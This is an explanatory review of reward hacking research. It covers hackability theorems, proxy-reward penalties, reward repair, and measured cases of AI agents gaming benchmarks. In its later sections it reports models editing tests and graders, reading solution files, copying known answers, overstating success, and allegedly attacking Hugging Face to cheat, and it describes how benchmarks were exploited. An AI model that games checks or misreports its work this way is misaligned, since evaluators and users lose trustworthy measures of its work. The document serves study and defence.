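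Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into a definition. Let *J*(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and *J*_proxy(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if the agent has two available policies, π and π′, with

*J*(π) > *J*(π′) and *J*_proxy(π) < *J*_proxy(π′).

A proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable if they never rank two available policies in opposite orders. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a reversal. The definition covers every pair of policies, not just the policy that is best under the proxy, because training often stops short of that policy and can jump suddenly from one kind of behaviour to another.

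Some unhackable pairs of rewards are uninteresting. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, so it never reverses the other reward's ranking of two policies. Equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any useful unhackable pairs exist between these two extremes.

### A robot with three rooms

Their example is a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. The table lists these rewards in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen. It shows four combinations of proxy and true reward, each with the two plans that come closest to a reversal.

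| Proxy | True reward | First plan | Second plan | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 0] | [1, 1, 1] | Attic: proxy 1, true 1 | Kitchen: proxy 0, true 1 | No |
| [1, 0, 0] | [1, 1, 1] | Attic: proxy 1, true 1 | Bedroom and kitchen: proxy 0, true 2 | Yes |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1.5, 2] | Attic and bedroom: proxy 2, true 2.5 | Kitchen: proxy 1, true 2 | No |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1.5, 3] | Attic and bedroom: proxy 2, true 2.5 | Kitchen: proxy 1, true 3 | Yes |

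In the first two rows, the designer leaves rooms out. Leaving out only the kitchen is safe, but leaving out the bedroom as well is not. In the last two rows, the designer ignores differences in value between rooms, which is safe unless the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together.

Skalse and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that a designer can leave out details as long as they matter less, taken together, than any single detail that remains. This is only a rough guide. Suppose the true reward is 2 for cleaning the attic, 3 for the bedroom and 1.5 for the kitchen, and the proxy is the same except that it gives 0 for the kitchen. The kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms, so the guide would allow leaving it out. But cleaning the bedroom scores 3 under both rewards, while cleaning the attic and kitchen scores 2 under the proxy and 3.5 under the true reward,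 so the proxy ranks the two plans in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that they have no simple rule and that a designer has to check every pair of plans.

### What changes when the robot can randomize

So far the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can instead clean each room with some probability, the proxy [1, 1, 0] in the first row of the table, which was safe before, becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 under both rewards. A robot that cleans the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time scores 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. Switching from the second robot to the first therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

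Chance has the same effect in the parcel robot example. A proxy that values the depot at 9 instead of 4 still ranks delivery, depot and loss in the correct order, but it misranks some policies that risk losing the parcel.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the whole set are equivalent on it. A set of policies is open if it contains, along with each policy, every policy with slightly different action probabilities. On any set that contains an open set, a proxy that ranks even one pair of policies differently from the true reward, if only by breaking a tie, must either be trivial or reverse the order of some pair.

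The reason is geometric. A policy's visit count *F*(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times it takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. Its return is

*J*(π) = the sum of *R*(*s*, *a*) × *F*(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions,

which is linear in the visit counts. For the cleaning robot, the probabilities of cleaning the three rooms play the role of visit counts.

Policies with equal true returns therefore lie on a flat surface in the space of visit counts, and so do policies with equal proxy returns. If the two surfaces through a policy cross, they divide its surroundings into four regions, and in one of these the proxy return is higher and the true return lower. An open set of policies extends a little way in every direction the environment allows, so it reaches into that region. The cleaning robot gets there if it raises its probability of cleaning the attic by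 0.01 and lowers that of the kitchen by 0.02, which adds 0.01 to the proxy return and takes 0.01 from the true return. Such steps are impossible only if the surfaces coincide and both returns rise in the same direction. Because both returns are linear in the visit counts, the agreement then extends from one small region to all policies in the set.

The theorem can still apply when a designer ignores policies that training would never produce. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. One such set is the policies that come within a fixed margin of the best proxy return, however small the margin. Another is the nearly deterministic policies, such as those that choose one action at least 99% of the time in every state.

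### A finite menu of policies

The argument fails if the agent can use only finitely many policies, such as the cleaning robot's eight fixed plans. Here Skalse and colleagues state a more hopeful theorem, that every reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. A designer can find one by gradually changing the true reward into its negative. Every ranking has reversed by the end, so at some point a first pair of policies must tie. The reward at that point is a proxy that ties policies the true reward ranks differently, but doesn't reverse any ranking.

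*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. If they do, every pair of policies ties at the same moment, and the proxy at that moment is trivial. The visit counts of any two policies lie on a line, as do those of three policies that clean the attic with probability 0, ½ and 1 and otherwise behave alike. A reward can only rank such policies in order along the line, in either direction, or tie them all, so no interesting proxy exists. The correction is minor, since few realistic sets of policies are collinear.

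A bigger limitation is that the safe proxy may be hardly simpler than the true reward. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. A simplified reward could give two of the policies equal value, but including a third made all four equal. Similarly, in the cleaning example, if a designer doesn't care about the attic once the other rooms are clean, the attic's reward has to be 0, so the robot also gets no reward for cleaning the attic when the other rooms are dirty.

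### Errors in the agent's model of the world

An agent can also go wrong with a perfect reward if it plans with an inaccurate model of what its actions do. Suppose a robot can cross an icy corridor for a reward of 10 or take a detour worth 5.5. Its model gives a 60% chance of getting through, so the corridor looks better, at 6. The real chance is 50%, so the corridor is worth only 5, less than the detour.

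*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines two models of an environment as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that, on any set of policies containing an open set, two models are exploitable unless they order the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The earlier proof for rewards does not carry over, because the return is linear in the rewards but not in the probabilities of moving between states. The new proof instead compares the directions in which the return rises under each model. If the directions differ, a small change in policy can raise one return and lower the other. If they match throughout an open set, the two orders must agree everywhere, because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. The theorem about rewards follows as a special case.

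Even with a finite set of policies, there may be no model that differs from reality in an interesting but harmless way. The paper gives three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order. This counterexample is fairly benign, because it also means no model can rank them wrongly.

The paper also offers a guarantee that tolerates small reversals. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest gap between the two models in the probability of any set of next states. The models never disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in both directions as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

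½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With γ = 0.9 the horizon is 10 steps, and keeping reversals below 1 point of return requires δ to be at most about 1.2%. Raising γ to 0.99 extends the horizon to 100 steps and lowers that limit to about 0.01%. Part of the difference is that 1 point is a tenth of the largest possible return in the first case and a hundredth in the second. Allowing reversals of up to a tenth of the largest return in both cases raises the second limit to about 0.11%, so planning ten times further ahead still requires a model about eleven times as accurate.

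### Small shifts as cheap moves

These theorems limit which proxies can survive changes an optimizer makes easily, though this is an inference that appears in neither paper. Small shifts in action probabilities are usually easy to make, since training largely consists of them, so an optimizer can usually reach an open set of policies. Where the contours of the proxy and the true reward cross, the agent can also move along the true reward's contour, which changes the proxy return but not the true return. The cleaning robot does this by moving one percentage point of probability from the kitchen to the attic. If all such shifts are easy, a non-trivial proxy survives them only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or exactly backwards.

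A single small shift gains very little, so it is worth making only if it takes even less effort or if many shifts add up, as they can over thousands of training steps. A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so it may be unable to adjust each probability independently, and the policies it can represent may not contain an open set. In that case the theorem doesn't rule out a safe proxy, but it doesn't help find one either.

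### Is the definition too strict?

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable if the proxy reverses the true ranking of two policies, even when their true rewards differ by only a millionth of a point. It also treats a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward the same as the opposite case. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change, which would score badly under a dishwashing reward and very well under the true one, but training is too unlikely to find this policy for it to be a concern. Simple behaviours with low proxy reward and high true reward are more troubling. An agent may find them early in training, and its good results may persuade people to trust the proxy before further optimization ruins those results.

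Hackable proxies often cause no trouble in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built imperfect proxies by hand in nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues still conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem implies that the rewards are almost certainly hackable, but showing that they cannot be safely optimized requires separate evidence about which reversals an optimizer is likely to find. Their advice to train a policy in a controlled setting and validate it before deployment is sensible either way.

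### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how people choose proxies. A designer who wants to shorten journeys might reward a fleet of self-driving cars for average speed, because higher speeds are correlated with shorter journeys in ordinary traffic. But the fleet can raise the average by blocking a motorway's on-ramp, which lets traffic on the motorway flow freely while cars on the ramp wait indefinitely.

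Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation *r* across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the two can differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy.

Under this definition they can prove a guarantee. Measure each gain as the change in average reward per step from the base policy, divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. Then

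true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)].

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. The bound holds for any policy that only reaches states and actions the base policy sometimes reaches.

This works because the proxy can be split into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that doesn't. The remainder has variance 1 − *r*² under the base policy, so a policy whose visits differ from the base policy's by χ² can gain at most √((1 − *r*²) × χ²) from it. Any further proxy gain must come from the true reward. With *r* = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the remainder can account for at most 0.3. A proxy gain of 0.4 therefore guarantees a true gain of at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125, but a proxy gain of 0.2 doesn't guarantee any true gain.

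A developer can therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Chatbot developers already use a KL penalty to keep a model near its starting point, but Laidlaw and colleagues change it in two ways. First, they replace KL with χ², which penalizes behaviour that is rare under the base policy much more heavily. If a policy spends half its time on something the base policy does 1% of the time, the χ² divergence is about 24 and the KL divergence is about 1.6. If the base policy does it only 0.01% of the time, χ² rises to about 2,500 but KL rises only to about 3.9.

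Second, they compare the states the policies reach as well as the actions they choose. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so its actions look almost the same, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a guarantee like theirs.

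They tested the idea in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with higher numbers better.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
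| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty led to hacking every time. The new penalty beat the base policy every time, closing about 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward for insulin, but only about 11% for lockdowns. For chatbots that give a single response, comparing visits is the same as comparing actions, so only the choice of divergence differed. The chatbot result is weak evidence for χ² over KL, because the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of the true reward for chatbots, but did not train on it because enough optimization could hack it too.

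The results probably overstate how well all the penalties work, since the table shows each at its best strength as judged by the true reward, which a designer can't see. A designer could use the theorem to choose a strength, but would first have to estimate *r*. The theorem also doesn't always guarantee an improvement when one is possible. For any *r* between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

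Shaping can also produce a reward that is perfectly safe but does not qualify as a proxy. Suppose a robot gets 1 for delivering a parcel, and a designer adds a potential of 1 while the robot holds it. Ignoring discounting, the robot now gets 1 at pick-up, loses 1 if it drops the parcel, and gets nothing on delivery. Every policy keeps its rank. But the true and shaped rewards are never nonzero at the same time, so they have a negative correlation under a base policy that delivers some parcels. Changing the unit or zero of either reward doesn't cause this problem, because these changes don't affect the correlation.

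### Repairing a proxy with feedback

Staying close to a base policy limits how good the new policy can become, which is a serious drawback when the base policy is poor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) changes the proxy instead. Its method trains a policy on the current proxy, collects preferences between that policy's runs and those of a reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the original proxy. It then repeats the process with the corrected proxy.

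Preferences alone don't determine how to correct the proxy. If it ranks two runs in the wrong order, the method could raise the score of the better run or lower that of the worse one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering, arguing that most recorded cases of reward hacking involve a proxy that scores bad behaviour too highly. They also discourage changes to runs that the proxy already ranks correctly. Both biases weaken as data accumulates.

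If the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, its true return is provably at least as high as the reference policy's. The repaired proxy is then unhackable in the strict sense, but only on a set of two policies, the trained one and the reference. The proof assumes that the preferences are error-free and reflect how far each run falls short of the best possible behaviour, and that every pair of runs the two policies can produce has been compared.

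The experiments used the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato settings and simulated preferences from the true reward. Each round used 361 comparisons for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic, which would be a lot of work for human judges. After two rounds, the repaired proxies gave much better policies than every competing method except in traffic, where the method tied with learning a reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every competitor and outperformed the reference policy in all four settings. It also did well with a randomly initialized reference policy, so the reference mainly has to provide a useful contrast.

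Learning a reward from scratch failed in the tomato setting, where a robot should water every tomato once. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward gave the robot credit each time it entered a square with a tomato, because runs that visited more tomatoes had always won the comparisons. The robot therefore stayed on one tomato instead of watering them all.

Repair can also stop too early. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a case in which the second policy beats the reference policy and the proxy ranks the two correctly, so no further correction is made even though a better policy exists. Further training on a repaired proxy maintained or improved the policies in the traffic and pandemic settings, but eventually made them worse in the insulin setting.

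## Which cheap changes have AI agents exploited?

Nearly every imperfect proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, so a designer needs to know which of these errors an optimizer is likely to exploit. The best guide is the errors that optimizers have already exploited. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind described a range of cases in *Specification Gaming* (2020). The title is the usual term for scoring well on a metric without doing what the metric was meant to reward. Many of the cases involve games or simulated robots and are simple enough to show exactly which change the metric failed to survive.

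The table sorts five cases by the change each agent exploited. The boat, the block and the grasping hand come from the 2020 catalogue, and the airline and software cases come from later tests of AI agents. The sorting comes from applying the working test, not from the catalogue.

| Kind of move | Substance | Quantity measured | Move | Metric that survives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a rewarded event | Finishing a boat race | Points for hitting targets | Circle and hit the same targets again | Progress along the course, minus any ground lost |
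| Reorienting the part measured | A red block standing on a blue one | Height of the red block's bottom face | Turn the red block over | Height of the red block's lowest point |
| Changing what the observer sees | A hand holding an object | A person's verdict from one camera | Put the hand between the camera and the object | Whether the object rises with the hand |
| Ignoring the task | Refusing a request that the rules forbid | Whether the airline's records are unchanged | Do nothing | Success on both the request and a permitted twin |
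| Altering the measuring process | Software that works | Results of tests the agent can edit | Change the tests | Results of tests outside the agent's reach |

The agent with the Lego blocks needed to act only once, while the boat, the circling bicycle and the vibrating soccer robot had to keep repeating their tricks. Its designers wanted it to pick up a red block and put it on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. If both blocks are 3 centimetres tall, putting the red block on the blue one raises that face from 0 to 3 centimetres. Turning the red block upside down on the table raises it by the same amount and is much easier.

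The designers had based the reward on the height of one face of the block, although they cared about where the whole block was. The height of the block's lowest point is a better choice because it is 0 whenever the block rests on the table. That height still rises if the agent holds the block in the air, so the designers would also have to check that the red block stays on the blue one after the agent lets go.

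In the grasping case, a person judged from a camera image whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. An image doesn't record depth, so a hand hovering between the camera and the object can look as if it is holding the object. A second camera to one side would make this much harder, because the two cameras' lines of sight meet only at the object. A hand can still be at the object without holding it, so the strictest check is to raise the hand and see whether the object rises too.

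An automated grader can also reward the appearance of success, as the person at the camera did. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. For one type of attack, its grader searched a log for a command that the attack uses but didn't check that the command had run, so an agent could pass without succeeding. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that this overstated agents' success by 32.5 percentage points.

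### Credit for ignoring the task

Doing nothing takes an agent the least effort, and it is enough to pass some tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can handle customers' requests to an airline and a shop. Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the rule and refuse. But τ-bench counts these tasks as successful whenever the records stay unchanged, so an agent that returns an empty response also passes. Zhu and colleagues found that impossible requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Their do-nothing agent therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

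For a similar reason, an agent can pass some τ-bench tasks by pasting the entire database into its reply. These tasks check only whether the reply contains certain text, so adding more text can never lower the score. They make up 2% of the airline set and raise the score an agent can get without reading any request to 40%.

To catch agents that respond the same way to every request, a designer can pair each impossible request with a possible one, such as the same change to a refundable ticket, and award a point only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always does nothing then scores 0, as does one that always makes the change. An agent that picks between the two with equal probability still passes a quarter of the pairs on average, or one set in sixteen if each set has four variants instead of two.

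Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven failed on task validity, seven failed on outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

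Perhaps the worst case was SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, which let agents write to its test files. An agent could replace the tests and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Other errors lowered scores. OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop computers, relied on live websites, and changes to those sites broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks. This reduced one agent's measured success on browser tasks by 28 percentage points, although nobody, including the agent, was trying to influence the score.

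### Copied answers and programs that fit the tests

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in an open-source program, finds the official fix online and submits it. None of the five moves describes this well. The bug is fixed, so whether anything has gone wrong depends on the substance. Copying the fix is good work for a company that wants a working program, but for an evaluator who wants to know whether the agent can fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet, it raises the score without changing the substance. In the checklist's terms, the outcome is then valid but the task is not.

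In guidance from November 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood what the evaluator expected. This is a sensible definition for measurement, since a score inflated by an innocent misunderstanding is as misleading as one inflated by deliberate cheating. But it works poorly for judging the model's character, which NIST treats as a separate issue.

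Copying can have a large effect on scores. Scale AI, a testing company cited by NIST, found that blocking access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance by about 15%. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how the software company Cursor reviewed 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. An AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking.

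In other tasks, copying makes the result useless. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asks agents to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, while keeping the resulting weights almost the same. The grader measures the running time and compares the new weights with reference weights. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* points out that an agent can copy the reference weights and skip the training. The script then runs fast and produces accurate weights, but it can't train another model. An evaluator could catch this by running the script on a model whose reference weights the agent could not read.

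Programs that fit only the tests also don't exactly match any case in the table. If a programmer takes a program that is wrong everywhere and adds the correct answers for the ten tested inputs, its score rises from 0 to 100%, but it still fails on almost every other input. The Lego block is the closest match, because there too the metric covers only one part of the thing and the agent changes only that part. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics chips, tested programs on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Some of those programs may contain honest mistakes that the tests missed, so the overestimate doesn't show how much gaming took place.

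The five kinds of move are therefore a useful list of changes to try on a new metric, but not a complete classification. A designer should also try copying an available answer.

### What an auditor can force

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that attacks benchmarks. A coding agent works out how a benchmark calculates its scores, searches for eight kinds of flaw, and builds and refines an attack. The flaws include answers stored where the agent can find them and graders that accept results from an environment the agent controls. The attack must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

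BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, its attack worked on fewer than 90% of the tasks, which vary widely. Most flaws affected either one task or the entire benchmark. One flaw in how the grader collects results can therefore matter more than many badly written tasks, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to how easy a benchmark is to game.

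The attacks most often altered the measuring process, either because the agent and grader were poorly separated or because the grader accepted results that the agent could influence. Repeating a rewarded event, the best-known failure in older games, would gain little on most of these benchmarks because an agent can usually pass each task only once.

Wang, Li and colleagues then had another coding agent patch the benchmarks. Almost all the original attacks stopped working, but BenchJack found new exploits in the patched versions. The share of hackable tasks stayed below half its original level on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Three rounds of attack and repair reduced that share from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

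These four benchmarks separated the agent from the grader better from the start. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that when the two share an environment, the designers have to rebuild the benchmark, because a patch leaves the agent able to interfere. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further attack. Claude Code ran both the attacks and the repairs, so a different attacker might find a flaw that it missed in both roles.

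An attack's success depends heavily on which model attempts it, as *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows. Rajan asked models to write wrong repairs that would pass the tests for 49 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the 49 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. BenchJack succeeded more often on the same benchmark because a single attack on the grader worked for almost every task, while Rajan's models had to find a separate wrong repair for each one.

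Rajan counted a repair as an exploit only if it behaved differently from the official repair when run. Without this check, an auditor can mistake a legitimate repair for an exploit. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the official repair, 31% of the supposed exploits that passed the tests matched the official repair except for trivial differences. The check may still overcount exploits, since two correct programs can behave differently in a case that nobody specified. Counting only differences in cases stated in the bug report lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

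### What models do unprompted

Even if an auditor can break a benchmark, a model taking the test may not try to. Rajan also examined 873 training runs, from another set of tasks, in which an agent's repair had passed the tests. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of these repairs wrong. Some were blatant gaming, such as code that recognised the exact input used in a test. Others look like ordinary mistakes, such as a program that loaded only 400 of 589 components, so probably fewer than 6.9% of the repairs involved gaming.

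METR had found much higher rates in some of its own tests. In January 2025, according to NIST, its researchers saw models modify tests or scoring code and gain access to existing answers, often successfully. On the fine-tuning task, METR reported hacking in almost every run. Rogero reproduces METR's results from June 2025 on the effect of different instructions:

| Instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
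|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of 5%, which would fit samples of about 20 runs. If so, the gap between 80% and 95% is only three runs and could easily be chance. But none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour.

These rates come from tasks where hacking was unusually common. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking among 10,919 runs. METR warns that this isn't a base rate either, because its researchers searched for suspicious runs and added more than a thousand in which they had told a model to misbehave. By June 2026, reward hacking was affecting METR's main results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public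 model METR had tested on that setup, and METR did not consider the scores a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on the same tasks, including searching logs and training a small classifier. The environment left shortcuts open, as public benchmarks often do, and the instructions did not mention them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never took one, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took one in 13.9% of runs. When models that display their reasoning took a shortcut, they explicitly justified it 72% of the time, often as a more efficient way to do the job.

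DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, but its later training relied mainly on examples of good answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6%. The difference between the two models' rates is too large to be chance, and it fits the idea that reinforcement learning teaches models to look for whatever raises the score. But training on good examples, which R1-Zero never had, might also teach models to avoid shortcuts. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, and Thaman calls the result an association for a similar reason.

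Thaman reports the same gap on all four families of tasks, but those figures deserve less weight. Each family has 60 scored steps (ten instances of six steps), so the lowest possible nonzero rate is 1.7%, yet V3's reported rates range from 0.4% to 0.8%. Comparisons within other companies are less controlled. OpenAI's o3 had a rate of 11.8% and GPT-4o 0.9%, but the two differ in much more than how much they relied on reinforcement learning. At Anthropic, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the higher rate, so later training against such behaviour could explain the drop.

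Models also took more shortcuts when honest work was harder. Thaman made a second version of each task with more data, decoys and tighter limits, but left the same shortcuts available. The median successful honest run took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0 to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although a rise that small in a single model could be due to chance. When Thaman chained tasks together, exploits rose sharply at the fifth step, the first where the agent had no way to check its own result. A metric that survives on easy tasks can therefore fail on harder ones, even with the same grader.

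Thaman made the shortcuts harder by protecting the files used for grading, limiting what agents could read, checking each step and randomising intermediate results. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the protections evidently did not hinder legitimate work. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and Thaman expects such measures to become less effective as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

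Some newer models try exploits even when they gain nothing. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 large software projects with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. An AI judge found an attempted exploit in 13.8% of 1,300 runs, and in 10.2% the agent submitted work that contained one. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 of these submissions, so none earned a reward. The audit could find only exploits that left a trace, so others may have got through. GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. Reward hacking also varied with the software around the model, accounting for 57% of GPT-5.5's analysed failures in one agent program and 24% in another.

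In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder containing the official solution and tests to each of 89 programming tasks and recorded whether agents opened those files. With no added instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 34.5% of tasks, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them, so an agent could have taken them for a legitimate resource. In one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The disclosure was honest, but the score would still be poor evidence of whether the agent could do the task unaided.

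Warnings helped more than they had in METR's 2025 experiment. A general request to avoid unintended solutions cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solution or test files cut it to zero. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose to 59.8% with the general request, and it still opened the files in 16.3% of tasks when told not to read the folder. Roth and colleagues consider the general request the most realistic condition, because designers can't warn agents about a leak they haven't noticed.

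A model's cheating rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rate on another. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on *EvilGenie* and on ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions so that an agent can pass only by cheating. The models cheated on 78–100% of the impossible tasks and on at most 2% of the tasks in *EvilGenie*. GLM-5.2 cheated the most of the four on solvable tasks and the least on impossible ones. A claim that one model is more prone to cheating than another therefore has to specify the kind of task.

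*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real transcripts of people working with coding agents. According to Rogero, agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and nearly 2% of the transcripts contained severe cases. Outside a benchmark, the metric is often the user's impression of the work, which an agent can improve by saying the job is done.

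## Do learned reward models ignore changes that do not matter?

Coding agents have gamed tests by reading hidden files and editing graders. A chatbot in training can usually change only its own words, but it can do that easily. It can turn an answer into bullet points, add a paragraph or leave out "I think". None of these edits requires more knowledge about the question, but if a learned reward model scores the edited answer higher, training will reinforce them.

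### Rewriting a benchmark

RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing passes 50% of items, and the best models pass 95% or more. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the items in 28 ways to test how much those results depend on wording, using ten of the leading reward models of December 2024.

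Nine of the changes use fixed templates, such as putting quotation marks around the text or encoding the prompt in a simple cipher. Ten imitate noise from ordinary use, including typos, paraphrases and translation into Spanish and back. The other nine apply to code, mathematics or harmful requests.

Few rewrites keep the meaning exactly. Wu and colleagues wrote the templates by hand to preserve meaning. For translation, conversion to speech and back, and word deletion, they used a program to measure each rewrite's similarity to the original and rejected those that scored below 0.7 out of 1. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked a small number themselves. Their main safeguard was to count changes in ranking instead of changes in score. For example, typos in both answers make both worse, but the better answer should still rank higher.

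The table shows accuracy before and after seven of the changes. Skywork-Reward gives each answer a score, while Skywork-Critic is a language model that reads both answers and picks one.

| Change | Skywork-Reward (8B) | Skywork-Critic (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around prompt and answers | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
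| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Swapped answer formats in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| Comments calling the right code "bad" and the wrong code "good" | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |
| The other answer's code added where it never runs | 93% → 15% | 99% → 49% |

The mathematics result exposes a flaw in RewardBench, which put every right answer in a box and every wrong one under a heading, so a reward model could pick the right answer by recognising the box. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy for nine of the ten models. The code comments had a large effect only when they differed between the answers. When Wu and colleagues marked every line of both programs "bad", the accuracy of these two models did not change.

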